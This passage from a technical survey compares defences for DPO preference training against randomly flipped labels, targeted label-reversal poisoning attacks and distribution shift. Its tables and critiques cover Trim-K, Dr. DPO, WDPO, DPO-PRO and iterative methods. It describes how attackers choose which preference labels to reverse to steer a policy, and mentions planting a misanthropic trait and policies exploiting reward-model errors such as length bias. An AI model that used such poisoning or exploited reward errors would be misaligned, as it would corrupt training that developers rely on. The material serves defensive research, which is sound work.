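Trim-K does best when the attack reverses exactly the pairs that Trim-K deletes. The remaining error of 0.018 comes from losing those pairs, and Trim-K has the same error when it deletes them from clean data. Soft trimming has a lower error on clean data, 0.007, but only partly removes the attack.

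The targeted attack chose which labels to reverse in order to push DPO towards a particular policy, and only 42% of its reversals were among the highest-scoring 30% of pairs. Trim-K therefore deleted about 20,000 reversed labels and 28,000 correct ones, which reduced the share of wrong labels only from 30% to 25%. That drop overstates the improvement, because 22% of all pairs had a score of zero and no effect on training. The embedding model received at most 256 tokens, with the prompt first, so long prompts probably left no room for the responses. Among the pairs that did affect training, the share of wrong labels fell from 38% to 36%. Trim-K ended further from clean DPO than training with no defence did.

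The penalty accounts for most of the protection against the targeted attack. It lowers the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130 without any trimming, and trimming lowers it further to 0.118. The test may favour the penalty, because the attacker's target was the clean policy reflected through the reference policy, so any method that stays near the reference policy will end up between the two. WDPO and KLDPO, two distributionally robust methods, had slightly lower divergences under attack, at 0.103 and 0.107, but were already at 0.096 and 0.089 with no attack.

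rDPO was the best method under random reversals, which its theory covers, and the worst under the targeted attack, where its correction also strengthens the labels that the attacker chose.

To test whether the scores matter, Yang and colleagues compared the penalised version of Trim-K with a control that deleted the same number of pairs at random from those with nonzero scores. Choosing by score reduced the divergence by 0.009 under the targeted attack and by 0.028 when the attacker reversed the highest-scoring pairs. However, random deletion did better on clean data and under random reversals, so deleting high-scoring pairs does more harm than deleting random ones when no attacker has targeted them.

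### Smaller attacks and a wrong guess of K

A second set of experiments used 6,000 training pairs from each of SHP, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, with targeted attacks on 5% to 30% of the labels. The table gives the KL divergence from clean DPO, averaged over three runs. This divergence is over the two responses in each held-out pair, so the values are not comparable with those above.

| Dataset and share reversed | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
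|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| SHP, 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF, 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF, 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback, 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback, 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

Trim-K without the penalty was no closer to clean DPO than undefended DPO was in any of the twelve combinations of dataset and attack size. With the penalty, it did much better than undefended DPO when the attacker reversed 20% or 30% of the labels, but the penalty alone did about as well. At 5%, the penalised methods ended at least twice as far from clean DPO as undefended DPO did, and at 10% they did better than undefended DPO only on SHP, by 0.001. If real attackers control only a few per cent of the labels, these results give a developer little reason to use trimming or this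 penalty.

The guarantee also requires K to be at least the true number of reversals, which a developer seldom knows. Yang and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels in a targeted attack and varied K from 0% to 32% of the labels. Without the penalty, hard trimming generally did worse as K increased, and on HH-RLHF the divergence rose from 0.082 to 0.110. With the penalty, K made little difference. The divergence fell from 0.039 to 0.036 on SHP and stayed between 0.063 and 0.064 on HH-RLHF.

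The best K for each run was selected by comparing the results with clean DPO on held-out pairs, which a developer without clean labels could not do. In eight of the nine runs of hard trimming without the penalty, the best K was 0, meaning no trimming. Across all four versions of the method, only 15 of the 36 selected values of K were large enough for the guarantee to apply.

### Small nonlinear policies

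In a neural network, reversing a comparison shifts the gradient by β times the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. This difference changes during training, so scores computed at the start become outdated and the proof no longer applies. Scoring the pairs for a full language model would also require computing a gradient for each pair.

Yang and colleagues tested Trim-K on a network with 32 input features, eight hidden units and 272 adjustable weights. They trained it on 6,000 SHP pairs, with a targeted attack on 30% of the labels. Over 100 candidate responses per prompt, the divergence from clean DPO was 0.213 for undefended DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K alone, 0.141 for DPO with the penalty and 0.115 for Trim-K with the penalty. Recomputing the scores every 500 steps lowered the divergence to 0.106 for Trim-K with the penalty and 0.294 for Trim-K alone, which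 was still worse than undefended DPO.

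## Distributionally robust DPO: training for the worst nearby dataset

Trim-K treats the clean dataset as the right one to learn from, so it does not prepare a model for users whose questions or preferences differ from those in the data. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) does so by choosing the policy that

minimises the largest average loss under any data distribution within distance ρ of the observed one.

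With a radius of ρ = 0, this is ordinary training. A larger radius covers bigger changes to the dataset but makes the policy more cautious. Several groups have applied the idea to DPO since 2024, and their methods treat reversed labels in opposite ways.

### Four distances, four pairs

Take a dataset of four pairs, each with weight 0.25, on which the policy's margins are 2, 1, 0 and −2. The average DPO loss is 0.82. Three common distances measure how far a new set of weights is from the original one:

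- Total variation is the amount of weight that moves. The worst case takes it from the pair with the lowest loss and gives it to the pair with the highest.
- Chi-squared distance is half the average squared relative change in the weights. Large changes are expensive, so the worst case changes each weight in proportion to how far the pair's loss is from the average.
- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence leads to weights proportional to exp(loss/τ), where a lower temperature τ corresponds to a larger radius.

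The table shows the worst-case weights when the radius is 0.2 for total variation, 0.11 for chi-squared and 0.10 for KL. Each radius raises the weight of pair D to 0.45.

| Pair | Margin | Loss | Total variation | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| B | 1 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| C | 0 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| D | −2 | 2.13 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

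The average loss rises to about 1.2 in each case. The Wasserstein distance also allows the examples themselves to change. It measures how far each example moves and averages this over the dataset. If we measure each move by the change in margin, an average limit of 0.1 per pair could move D's margin alone from −2 to −2.4, which raises its loss from 2.13 to 2.49. The same move on A would raise its loss by only 0.06, because the loss is much flatter there.

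### A high loss has two explanations

Pair D may come from a small group of users whose wishes the policy has not yet learnt. If that group will be larger after release, the developer wants extra weight on D. But D's label may instead be reversed, in which case the extra weight makes the damage worse.

Worst-case reweighting with KL weights increases the influence of reversed labels. When the policy ranks similar pairs correctly by a margin m, the loss on a pair with a reversed label is higher by m than on a correctly labeled one. DPO already gives the reversed pair e^m times the gradient weight, and the reweighting multiplies that ratio by e^(m/τ). At m = 3 and τ = 1, the ratio rises from about 20 to about 400.

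If one label in ten is reversed at random, KL reweighting at τ = 1 stops at a margin of 1.1, half of DPO's 2.2. The policy still ranks the pair correctly but with less confidence. An attacker who reverses every label on one subject is a more serious problem. If the policy has learnt the correct preferences from related data, the reversed pairs will have high losses, and the reweighting will give them more influence on training.

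### Dr. DPO uses the best case

Dr. DPO, the best-known method in this family, trains for the most favourable nearby dataset rather than the worst one. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as optimising against worst-case pairs, but its objective maximises the log-likelihood over nearby datasets, and the log-likelihood is the negative of the loss.

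To derive the weights, choose q₁, …, q_n, adding up to 1, to minimise

sum of (qᵢ × lossᵢ) + β′ × KL(q ‖ equal weights).

Setting the derivative to zero gives qᵢ proportional to exp(−lossᵢ/β′). The minus sign is the whole difference from KL-based DRO. Putting these weights back into the objective gives the Dr. DPO loss:

−β′ × log(average of exp(−loss/β′)).

Since exp(−loss) is σ(m), the weights are proportional to σ(m)^(1/β′). At the default β′ = 1, the four pairs in the table have weights of 0.39, 0.33, 0.22 and 0.05, so D loses most of its influence. In Wu and colleagues' two-pair example, the pair with the lower loss also gets more weight, nearly all of it at β′ = 0.1.

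Dr. DPO therefore belongs with the losses that limit the influence of suspicious labels. At β′ = 1 the full gradient weight is proportional to σ(m)σ(−m), as in SymPO's sigmoid loss. The same policy minimises both losses over a whole dataset, so SymPO's argument about random flips also applies to Dr. DPO at this setting. This formula gives extreme wrong labels a weight that falls to zero, although Fujisawa and colleagues listed Dr. DPO among the losses under which such labels keep their influence.

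The published guarantee is harder to accept, because its inequality runs the wrong way. Under the guarantee, the average DPO loss on any distribution within a set KL distance of the data is at most the Dr. DPO loss plus an error that vanishes as the dataset grows. The observed distribution is within that distance, but in the four-pair example its average loss is 0.82 and the Dr. DPO loss is only 0.58. Repeating the four pairs a million times changes neither number, so the gap remains as the error vanishes. The Dr. DPO loss is optimistic, so it cannot be an upper bound on the worst-case average loss.

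### Does DPO already resist low-quality responses?

Wu and colleagues distinguish reversed labels from low-quality responses, such as rambling or incoherent text, and argue that DPO already has some resistance to the latter. DPO's KL penalty amounts to searching for the best policy within some KL radius of the reference policy. They interpret the search as a form of DRO and relate β to the radius:

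β = √(variance of the reward under the reference policy / (2 × radius)).

Quadrupling the radius halves β. If low-quality text has damaged the reference policy, a good policy is further from it, and a smaller β lets training move that far.

That reasoning is sound as advice about β, but it does not protect against a worst case, because the search is for the highest reward in the region. The experiments are also narrower than the claim. Wu and colleagues added poor responses to the supervised training that comes before DPO and kept the preference pairs unchanged. On HH-RLHF, the best β fell as they used more rejected responses in that earlier stage. In a test on film reviews with only low-quality data, β = 0.01 did better than 0.1. These results show that DPO can recover from a poor starting model, but they provide little evidence about poor responses in the preference pairs.

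For reversed labels, lowering β did not restore performance at a 40% flip rate, which motivated Dr. DPO. In tests on HH-RLHF with Pythia-2.8B, as flips rose from 0% to 40%, the share of test pairs ranked correctly fell from 63.6% to 55.2% under DPO, from 64.4% to 57.1% under rDPO and from 66.2% to 58.8% under Dr. DPO. Most of Dr. DPO's lead was already present at 0%. The win rate against the dataset's preferred responses, judged by GPT-4, fell from 54.4% to 49.0% under DPO but rose from 56.7% to 61.7% under Dr. DPO. There is no obvious reason why reversing 40% of the labels should improve a model, so some of the 12.7-point gap at 40% is probably chance.

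### Wasserstein and KL DPO

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) trains for the worst case to get a policy that still works when users' preferences differ from those in the data. It proposes two methods, WDPO, which uses the Wasserstein distance, and KLDPO, which uses KL divergence.

For log-linear policies with bounded weights, they prove that the distance between the weights learnt from n pairs and the ideal robust weights is, with high probability, at most of the order

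√(K/μ) × n^(−1/4).

Here K is the largest possible loss, and μ is the smallest curvature of the loss in any direction under any distribution within the radius. The data must therefore have good coverage even after the worst permitted change. The KL bound has the same rate, with an extra factor that grows exponentially with K. Plain DPO has a faster rate of n^(−1/2), and it is not known whether a better proof could close this gap.

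The robust weights in this theorem are the ones an unlimited dataset from the same source would give. If that source contains reversed labels, the policy converges to weights that those labels have distorted. The theorem also does not bound the suboptimality gap for the new users.

Solving the exact problem is impractical for a language model, so both methods use approximations. WDPO adds a penalty on how sharply each pair's loss changes when its input changes slightly, which matches the Wasserstein problem when the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. KLDPO multiplies each pair's loss by a weight proportional to exp(loss/τ). Some reported runs use τ = 0.005, which gives a pair whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's about 22,000 times the weight. The pair with the highest loss in a batch can therefore determine the whole update.

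If one in ten labels on similar pairs were reversed, the stopping margin at τ = 0.005 would be 0.01, and the policy would barely move from its starting point. A milder version of this effect may explain why, in the Trim-K experiments, WDPO and KLDPO ended almost as far from clean DPO without an attack as with one.

Xu and colleagues tested shifts in preference, not label flips. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 on labels that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then evaluated it as the reward shifted towards anger. DPO did best near the training mix but got worse as the shift grew, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed stable. In another, they trained a small Llama model on two qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity, and scored it on five, including three absent from training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five.

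The largest gains came on general benchmarks. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, KLDPO raised the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 62% to 75%, and on hard mathematics problems from 3% to as much as 24%. The score on MuSR, a set of multistep puzzles, fell from 44% to 36% or lower. The DPO baseline looks weak. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) trained the same Llama model with plain DPO on labels from the same reward model, though with a different training procedure. Their model scored 75.4% on IFEval and 19.5% on mathematics. KLDPO's gains may therefore come more from avoiding the damage of a badly tuned DPO run than from preparing the model for new tasks.

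### Total-variation DPO

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, address shifts in the prompts and measure the size of a shift by total variation. For each small batch, a solver finds the example weights within the radius that give the highest loss, and a gradient step with those weights updates the policy.

By their theorem, again for log-linear policies, training needs about 1/t² steps with about 1/t² pairs in each to bring the expected worst-case loss within a tolerance t of its minimum, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is about 1/t⁴ pairs in total, so halving the tolerance takes sixteen times as many. This resembles the n^(−1/4) rate for WDPO, but that rate is for the distance between weights. In the WDPO proof, the excess loss shrinks faster, as n^(−1/2), and the slower rate comes from converting loss into distance.

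Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection and tested it on held-out pairs from the same collection and on two other datasets. They did not flip any labels.

| Radius ρ | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.2 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
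| 1.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

At ρ = 1, the worst case can put all the weight on a single pair in each batch, yet the score on the training collection was the highest of all. DRO should lower scores on familiar data and raise them on unfamiliar data. Here scores on familiar data improved as much as any others, which suggests that plain DPO had not finished learning and that extra weight on hard pairs sped it up. For reward models trained in the same way, however, the average score on the RewardBench test rose from 72.3% to 72.9% at ρ = 0.2 but dropped to 46.4% at ρ = 1.

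### DPO-PRO: doubt about the label only

A worst case over whole examples can involve prompts and responses that no user will ever see. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that developers control the prompts and responses, and that the preferences are the unreliable part. Their method, DPO-PRO, leaves everything else fixed. It starts from an estimate q of the probability that people prefer response A to response B, and considers every probability p with

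(p − q)² ≤ ρ × q(1 − q),

which is a chi-squared limit on one label. The worst case moves q by √(ρq(1 − q)) towards the response that the policy currently disfavours, stopping at 0 or 1. Substituting this into the DPO loss gives plain DPO plus a penalty of √(ρq(1 − q)) × |m|, unless p reaches 0 or 1. Training needs no inner search and no approximation.

Suppose q = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1. If the policy favours A, the worst case lowers A's probability to 0.56, and the best margin falls from 0.85 to 0.22. For any q between about 0.35 and 0.65, the best margin is zero. DPO-PRO thus learns no preference between the two responses when labels are closely split, whereas SymPO and ROPO exaggerate the majority preference.

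DPO-PRO needs graded preferences, from several votes or an AI judge's probabilities. With a single yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1, so the penalty disappears and the method is identical to DPO. DPO-PRO also does not correct for flipped labels. Like cDPO, it further weakens preferences that noise has already weakened. If the true preference is 90% and 30% of labels are flipped, q becomes 0.66, and the worst case at ρ = 0.1 lowers it to 0.51. Kim and colleagues prove that their gradient is exact, but they do not bound the suboptimality gap.

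They trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, treated a reward model's preference probabilities as the true ones, and mixed each probability with its complement at a rate of 0, 0.3 or 0.6. The table gives percentage win rates against the dataset's preferred responses, judged first by the reward model and then by GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | Reward model: 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | GPT-4o-mini: 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
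| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

With no added noise, DPO-PRO ranks first at the two smaller radii when judged by the reward model, but behind both rivals at every radius when judged by GPT-4o-mini. At a noise level of 0.3, Dr. DPO ranks first, DPO second and every version of DPO-PRO below them on both measures and on average reward. Kim and colleagues nevertheless write that DPO-PRO performs best on the reward-model measures at all noise levels.

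DPO-PRO leads on every measure at a noise level of 0.6, but at that level more than half of each preference is reversed. The training signal therefore favours the worse response, and the method that learns least from it does best. A penalty that keeps margins small is bound to help in this setting, and stopping training early would help for the same reason.

A second test used DPO-PRO at ρ = 0.1 to train Llama-3-8B to write reward functions for a maternal health programme, which uses them to decide which women to call. Without noise, the win rates were 55% for DPO, 40% for Dr. DPO and 35% for DPO-PRO. At a noise level of 0.3, DPO fell to 45%, while Dr. DPO rose to 55% and DPO-PRO to 64%. Chance probably affected these figures a good deal, because both robust methods improved sharply when their labels got worse.

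### SGPO: a worst case that changes nothing

In *Stackelberg Self-Annotation*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply the Wasserstein distance directly to the margins. Their framework, SGPO, is a game in which the policy moves first and an adversary responds with the worst distribution of margins within a radius r. They prove that the policy's regret, its shortfall from the best policy under that distribution, is at most 2r, and claim that DPO has no such guarantee.

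Their own lemma undermines the comparison. The slope of the DPO loss never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so moving margins by an average of r raises the average loss by at most r. If margins can take any value, the worst case reaches this limit by moving a tiny share of the weight to a hugely negative margin. The robust loss is then the DPO loss plus the constant r, so the same policy is best under both. The definition of regret is also flawed. It scores a distribution of margins without reference to the policy, so every policy gets the same score and the regret is always zero.

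The practical algorithm, SSAPO, differs from DPO because it restricts the margins to a window and solves the problem approximately in small groups. It starts from 2,000 labelled pairs and has the model label the rest over several rounds. When Chu and colleagues reversed a quarter of the starting labels, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 26.9% to 19.7% with Mistral-7B but rose from 33.3% to 43.7% with Llama-3-8B. They attribute the rise to regularisation. The test did not include a DPO run on the same reversed labels, so it cannot show whether the robust step helped.

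### Testing noise and shift together

The original studies mostly tested one problem or the other.

| Method | Label noise tested | Distribution shift tested |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | Random flips of 10 to 40% | None |
| WDPO and KLDPO | None | New mixes of preferences, general benchmarks |
| Total-variation DPO | None | Other preference datasets |
| DPO-PRO | Preferences mixed with their opposites at 0.3 and 0.6 | None |
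| SSAPO | 25% of starting labels reversed | None |
| TPO | Random flips, and flips of the clearest pairs | Groups, prompts, preferences, and all three at once |

TPO, from October 2026, gives each source of change its own radius. It gives more weight to the groups of users with the highest loss, perturbs the numerical representation of each prompt in the most harmful direction, and lets a share s of each label be wrong. The label part adds s × m to the DPO loss when the margin m is positive and nothing when it is negative. The best margin is log((1 − s)/s), as in cDPO, so this part limits confidence without correcting flips. The error in the learnt weights shrinks as n^(−1/4), where n is the size of the smallest group, so one rare group can determine the guarantee.

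Jian and Yang found that rDPO did best under random label flips, as its theory predicts. When they flipped the pairs with the largest reward differences, Dr. DPO did well at low flip rates and TPO did best at high ones.

They measured the share of pairs that each model ranked correctly before and after the shift. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, changing groups, prompts and preferences together reduced DPO's accuracy from 86.9% to 82.6%, Dr. DPO's from 84.8% to 81.3%, TPO's from 87.0% to 85.3%, and WDPO's only from 84.9% to 84.2%. WDPO was therefore two points less accurate than DPO on familiar data but 1.6 points more accurate on unfamiliar data. With Llama-3.2-1B, WDPO trailed DPO by 1.2 points before the shift and still trailed by 0.7 after it.

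## Training in rounds on fresh preferences, and what noise does to it

Distributionally robust methods prepare a policy for data that differ from its training set. Training in rounds reduces that difference by collecting new comparisons of the policy's responses as the policy changes. Each round also adds wrong labels, and their effects can build up.

### One round of iterative DPO

Iterative DPO is the simplest form of training in rounds. It repeats four steps:

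1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Have a person, a reward model or another language model pick a winner and a loser.
3. Train the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss.
4. Make the trained policy the reference policy for the next round.

Replacing the reference policy weakens the KL penalty. In the exact solution of DPO's objective, one round multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β), apart from normalisation, where r is the reward implied by the labels. The next round starts from that result and multiplies it again. If the labeller's reward stays the same, the policy after k rounds is proportional to

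π_ref(y|x) × exp(k × r(x, y)/β),

where π_ref is the original reference policy. Three rounds at β = 0.1 therefore have the same ideal endpoint as one round at β = 0.033. If the developer keeps the original reference policy throughout, extra rounds leave the ideal endpoint where it was and only help the policy get there.

### What fresh responses add

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) quantifies the benefit of the better coverage that fresh samples provide. To bring the trained weights within a given distance of the ideal ones, DPO on a fixed dataset needs a number of pairs proportional to 1/distance². With fresh samples, and batches large enough for learning to start, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/distance. For a distance of 0.01, these factors are 10,000 for pairs and 4.6 for rounds, before constants. However, label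 flips change the weights that uncorrected DPO converges to, so faster convergence can also mean reaching the wrong weights sooner.

Few experiments compare the two approaches at equal labelling cost. In the clearest result, from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), RLHF on a fixed dataset needed more than 200,000 choices to match the win rate that an online method reached with 20,000. The online method also selected comparisons for how informative they would be, so the tenfold saving is not due to fresh responses alone. Neither method was iterative DPO, which usually doesn't select comparisons this way. The paper extrapolates to a 1,000-fold saving at a million choices.

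### How errors carry over

The formula for k rounds applies to the labeller's mistakes as well as its correct judgements. If a reward model overrates one response by 0.2 and β is 0.1, one round multiplies that response's odds relative to an equally good one by about 7, and three rounds by about 400.

Random flips are less dangerous in this idealised setting. If the rewards of two responses differ by 1 and 30% of labels are flipped, each round of DPO adds a margin of 0.37 in favour of the better response, compared with 1 on clean labels. The margin reaches 1.1 after three rounds, so the policy still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. With 70% flipped, each round adds 0.37 in favour of the worse response.

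*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) explains why a fixed, imperfect labeller is the harder case. Training favours the responses that the labeller overrates, so it amplifies errors that would otherwise average out. Sampling more responses gives the policy more chances to find such errors. In mathematics, for example, *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes how extra attempts make it more likely that some wrong answer passes an imperfect checker and is labelled the winner.

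The effect is visible even when no labels are deliberately flipped. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, ran three rounds of iterative DPO on Mistral-7B as a baseline. PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model, labelled the responses and rated each round's model above the previous one. On outside tests, however, the gains did not last. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 17.1% to 23.8% in the first round and 24.2% in the second, then fell to 22.3% in the third. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 41.9% to 32.3%, with most of the loss in the third round. Responses became 31% longer, and Wu and colleagues note that PairRM may favour long ones.

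Each round used a new third of 60,000 prompts, so the second round doubled the number of labelled pairs for a gain of 0.4 points. The baselines did not include a single pass of DPO over all the prompts, which would have been the comparison with the same number of labelled pairs. Another team trained the same starting model with three rounds of DPO, using the same labeller, and reached 26.4% on AlpacaEval 2. The third-round decline on that benchmark is therefore not inevitable, although that team's model also scored below the starting model on GSM8K.

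Restarting from the original model in each round is one way to stop the shifts from adding up. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested whether a trait planted in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, such as misanthropy, would grow stronger over repeated cycles of DPO. Neither of the two traits grew when each cycle restarted from the initial model. This is reassuring about feedback from a planted trait, but the result may not carry over to a labeller that makes the same mistake every time.

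A developer can also collect new labels where the preference model is most likely to be wrong. Formenti and colleagues train one policy to write a response and a second to write an alternative, chosen so that several preference models disagree about which is better. People could then label those comparisons. In small tests with simulated true preferences, the trained policies found more pairs that the preference models misranked than untrained policies did. The search cannot find mistakes that all the preference models share, because it relies on their disagreement.

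### A test with flipped labels

To measure how noise builds up, *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B for three rounds with different flip rates. The flip rate is the share of labels flipped at random in every round. The first round used 12,000 human-labelled pairs from HH-RLHF. In later rounds, the policy wrote new responses to the training prompts, and UltraRM-13B, a reward model, chose the winners. GPT-4.1-nano compared the trained models' responses with the starting model's, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The table also includes the paper's remedy, TPMM-DPO, which is the same as iterative DPO in the first round.

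| Method and round | No flips | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods, round 1 | 58.2 | 56.8 | 53.0 | 50.6 | 49.2 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 62.0 | 61.5 | 55.4 | 50.1 | 46.7 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 63.9 | 59.7 | 53.2 | 49.0 | 42.8 |
| TPMM-DPO, round 2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 57.4 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| TPMM-DPO, round 3 | 70.8 | 68.4 | 58.9 | 50.1 | 46.4 |

The largest decline, from 49.2% to 42.8% at a flip rate of 70%, is the least informative, because most labels at that rate favour the worse response. A method that learns from them should get worse with every round. At a flip rate of 50%, the labels carry no information, and the policy hardly changed.

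At 10% and 30% noise, iterative DPO improved in the second round and lost about two points in the third. The idealised calculation predicts only slower progress at these rates, so the loss must come from something it leaves out, such as overfitting to reversed pairs in a finite dataset. With about 1,000 test prompts, a two-point drop could also be chance. At 10%, however, the win rate on UltraFeedback prompts also dropped, from 57.4% to 51.1%, and the average reward fell below its first-round level.

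The rise between the first two rounds also has more than one possible cause. The responses became more recent, but a reward model also replaced people as the labeller, and it may be more consistent than the HH-RLHF annotators.

Three rounds also use three times as many labels as one. At a flip rate of 10%, rDPO reached a win rate of 65.9%, higher than any round of iterative DPO. Fu and Xue list no rounds for rDPO and describe it as a single-round method. If they ran it for one round, correcting the loss helped more than adding two rounds of uncorrected training.

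### Merging the models from earlier rounds

TPMM-DPO changes only the reference policy. Iterative DPO uses the latest model, whereas TPMM-DPO averages the weights of all the models so far:

θ_merged = α₀θ₀ + α₁θ₁ + … + α_tθ_t,

where the shares α are positive and add up to 1. Training learns the shares and leaves the models themselves unchanged. It chooses shares under which the merged model gives the labelled winners higher probability than the losers, with a bonus for spreading the shares across several models. The next round of DPO then uses the merged model as its reference, and the final product is the policy from the last round.

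A log-linear policy shows why this limits the build-up of errors. If one ideal round shifts the policy by 1, three rounds of iterative DPO shift it by 3. If merging weights the earlier policies equally, the second round's reference policy is the average of 0 and 1, so that round ends at 1.5. The third reference is the average of 0, 1 and 1.5, so the third round ends at 1.83. Merging shrinks the useful part of the shift by the same factor as the errors, so in this simple case a larger β would have much the same effect.

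In the experiment, TPMM-DPO kept improving through the third round at flip rates of 0%, 10% and 30%. After that round, it led iterative DPO by 6.9, 8.7 and 5.7 points respectively. Most of the lead was present without flips, so merging probably helps mainly by restraining training that has gone too far. At a 10% flip rate, the win rate was 68.4% with learned shares but only 63.7% with equal shares. Without the bonus for spreading the shares, they collapsed onto a single model and the win rate was 63.0%.

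No theorem supports the method. The pairs that determine the shares also contain flipped labels, so if most labels on a subject were wrong, training would favour the model that had best learnt the error.

### A bound for corruption, overoptimisation and length

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, prove bounds for both fixed datasets and training in rounds. Their method, DPO-COV, combines three changes to the DPO loss. On a fixed dataset, the loss on one pair is

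−log σ(m + ω(|y_w| − |y_l|) + δ) + λ|δ| − βη log π(y_w|x).

The offset δ and its penalty come from R³M and allow for a wrong label. The term with ω attributes part of the preference to response length, measured as the number of tokens |y|, so a longer winner needs a smaller margin. The last term raises the probability of responses that labellers preferred. This keeps the policy near responses the data cover and discourages overoptimisation, in which a policy exploits errors in the learned reward.

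For training in rounds, the last term becomes +βη log π(y₀|x), where y₀ is a response from the reference policy. This lowers the probability of familiar responses, which encourages the policy to try others that labellers can then judge. In the theoretical version, each round adds a pair with one response from the reference policy and one from the current policy, then retrains on all the pairs so far. The reference policy never changes, so the shifts do not multiply as they do in iterative DPO.

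The bounds concern a penalised suboptimality gap, which subtracts ω times the length and β times the KL divergence from the true reward. Let rewards lie between 0 and R, and let A be the sum of the true offsets' sizes, which measures the total corruption. With high probability, the gap is at most

(G² + 1)(3 + e^R) × √((A + 5K)/n) for a fixed dataset of n pairs, and

37(3 + e^R) log T × √(G′(A + K′)/T) on average over T rounds.

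K and K′ grow with the size of the reward class and the confidence required. G measures how well the fixed data cover the best policy. G′ is smaller when one policy could cover the responses of every other policy. It does not depend on data collected beforehand, which is the theoretical gain from collecting data during training.

Both bounds shrink at roughly the usual rate of one over the square root of the number of pairs if A grows no faster than the logarithm of that number. This allows very little corruption. When two responses are equally good, an offset of 4 makes the attacker's choice 98% likely. With 60,000 pairs the logarithm is 11, so an attacker could corrupt only about three pairs this strongly.

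Random flips alone exceed the allowance, because they change the preference probability on every pair where one response is better. At ε = 0.1 and a reward difference of 1, the offset is 0.22 per pair, so A grows in proportion to n. If every pair is like this and R and G are both 1, the first bound never falls below 5.4, even though rewards range only from 0 to 1. The second bound is looser. At R = 1 and T = 60,000, its factors other than G′, A and K′ already come to 9.5.

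The theorems also require λ to be at least σ(R), which the gradient weight never exceeds when rewards lie between 0 and R. The offsets that protect against wrong labels are therefore all zero, as in R³M's own theorem. The bounds do limit the damage from a small amount of corruption, but they do so equally for a method with no offsets.

Chen and colleagues tested smaller values of λ on a 7-billion-parameter model with about 7,000 preference pairs. The multi-round version had three rounds, each combining half of the original data with new pairs labelled by a preference model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 4.9%.

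| Method | Fixed data | Fixed data, 25% flipped | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.3 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Offsets only | 7.0 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| DPO-COV, all three changes | 7.6 | 6.5 | 7.9 |

With 805 prompts and win rates near 7%, the sampling error is about 0.9 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Offsets alone did best on the flipped data. Training in rounds added at most 0.3 points to any method in the table, and the comparison did not hold the number of labels equal.

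The other two changes were probably too weak to matter much. At the chosen ω of 0.0005, a winner that is 200 tokens longer changes the argument of the loss by only 0.1. At the start of training, the term against overoptimisation has a gradient on the winner's log-probability that is a thousandth the size of DPO's.

### Self-play finds the equilibrium of the labels

Iterative DPO and DPO-COV both assume a hidden reward, but some preferences do not fit one. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards can reproduce all three majorities. Self-play methods treat training as a game between two policies, which a policy wins when its response is preferred. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, which here is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. If the three majorities in the cycle are the same size, the equilibrium policy gives each response a probability of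 one third.

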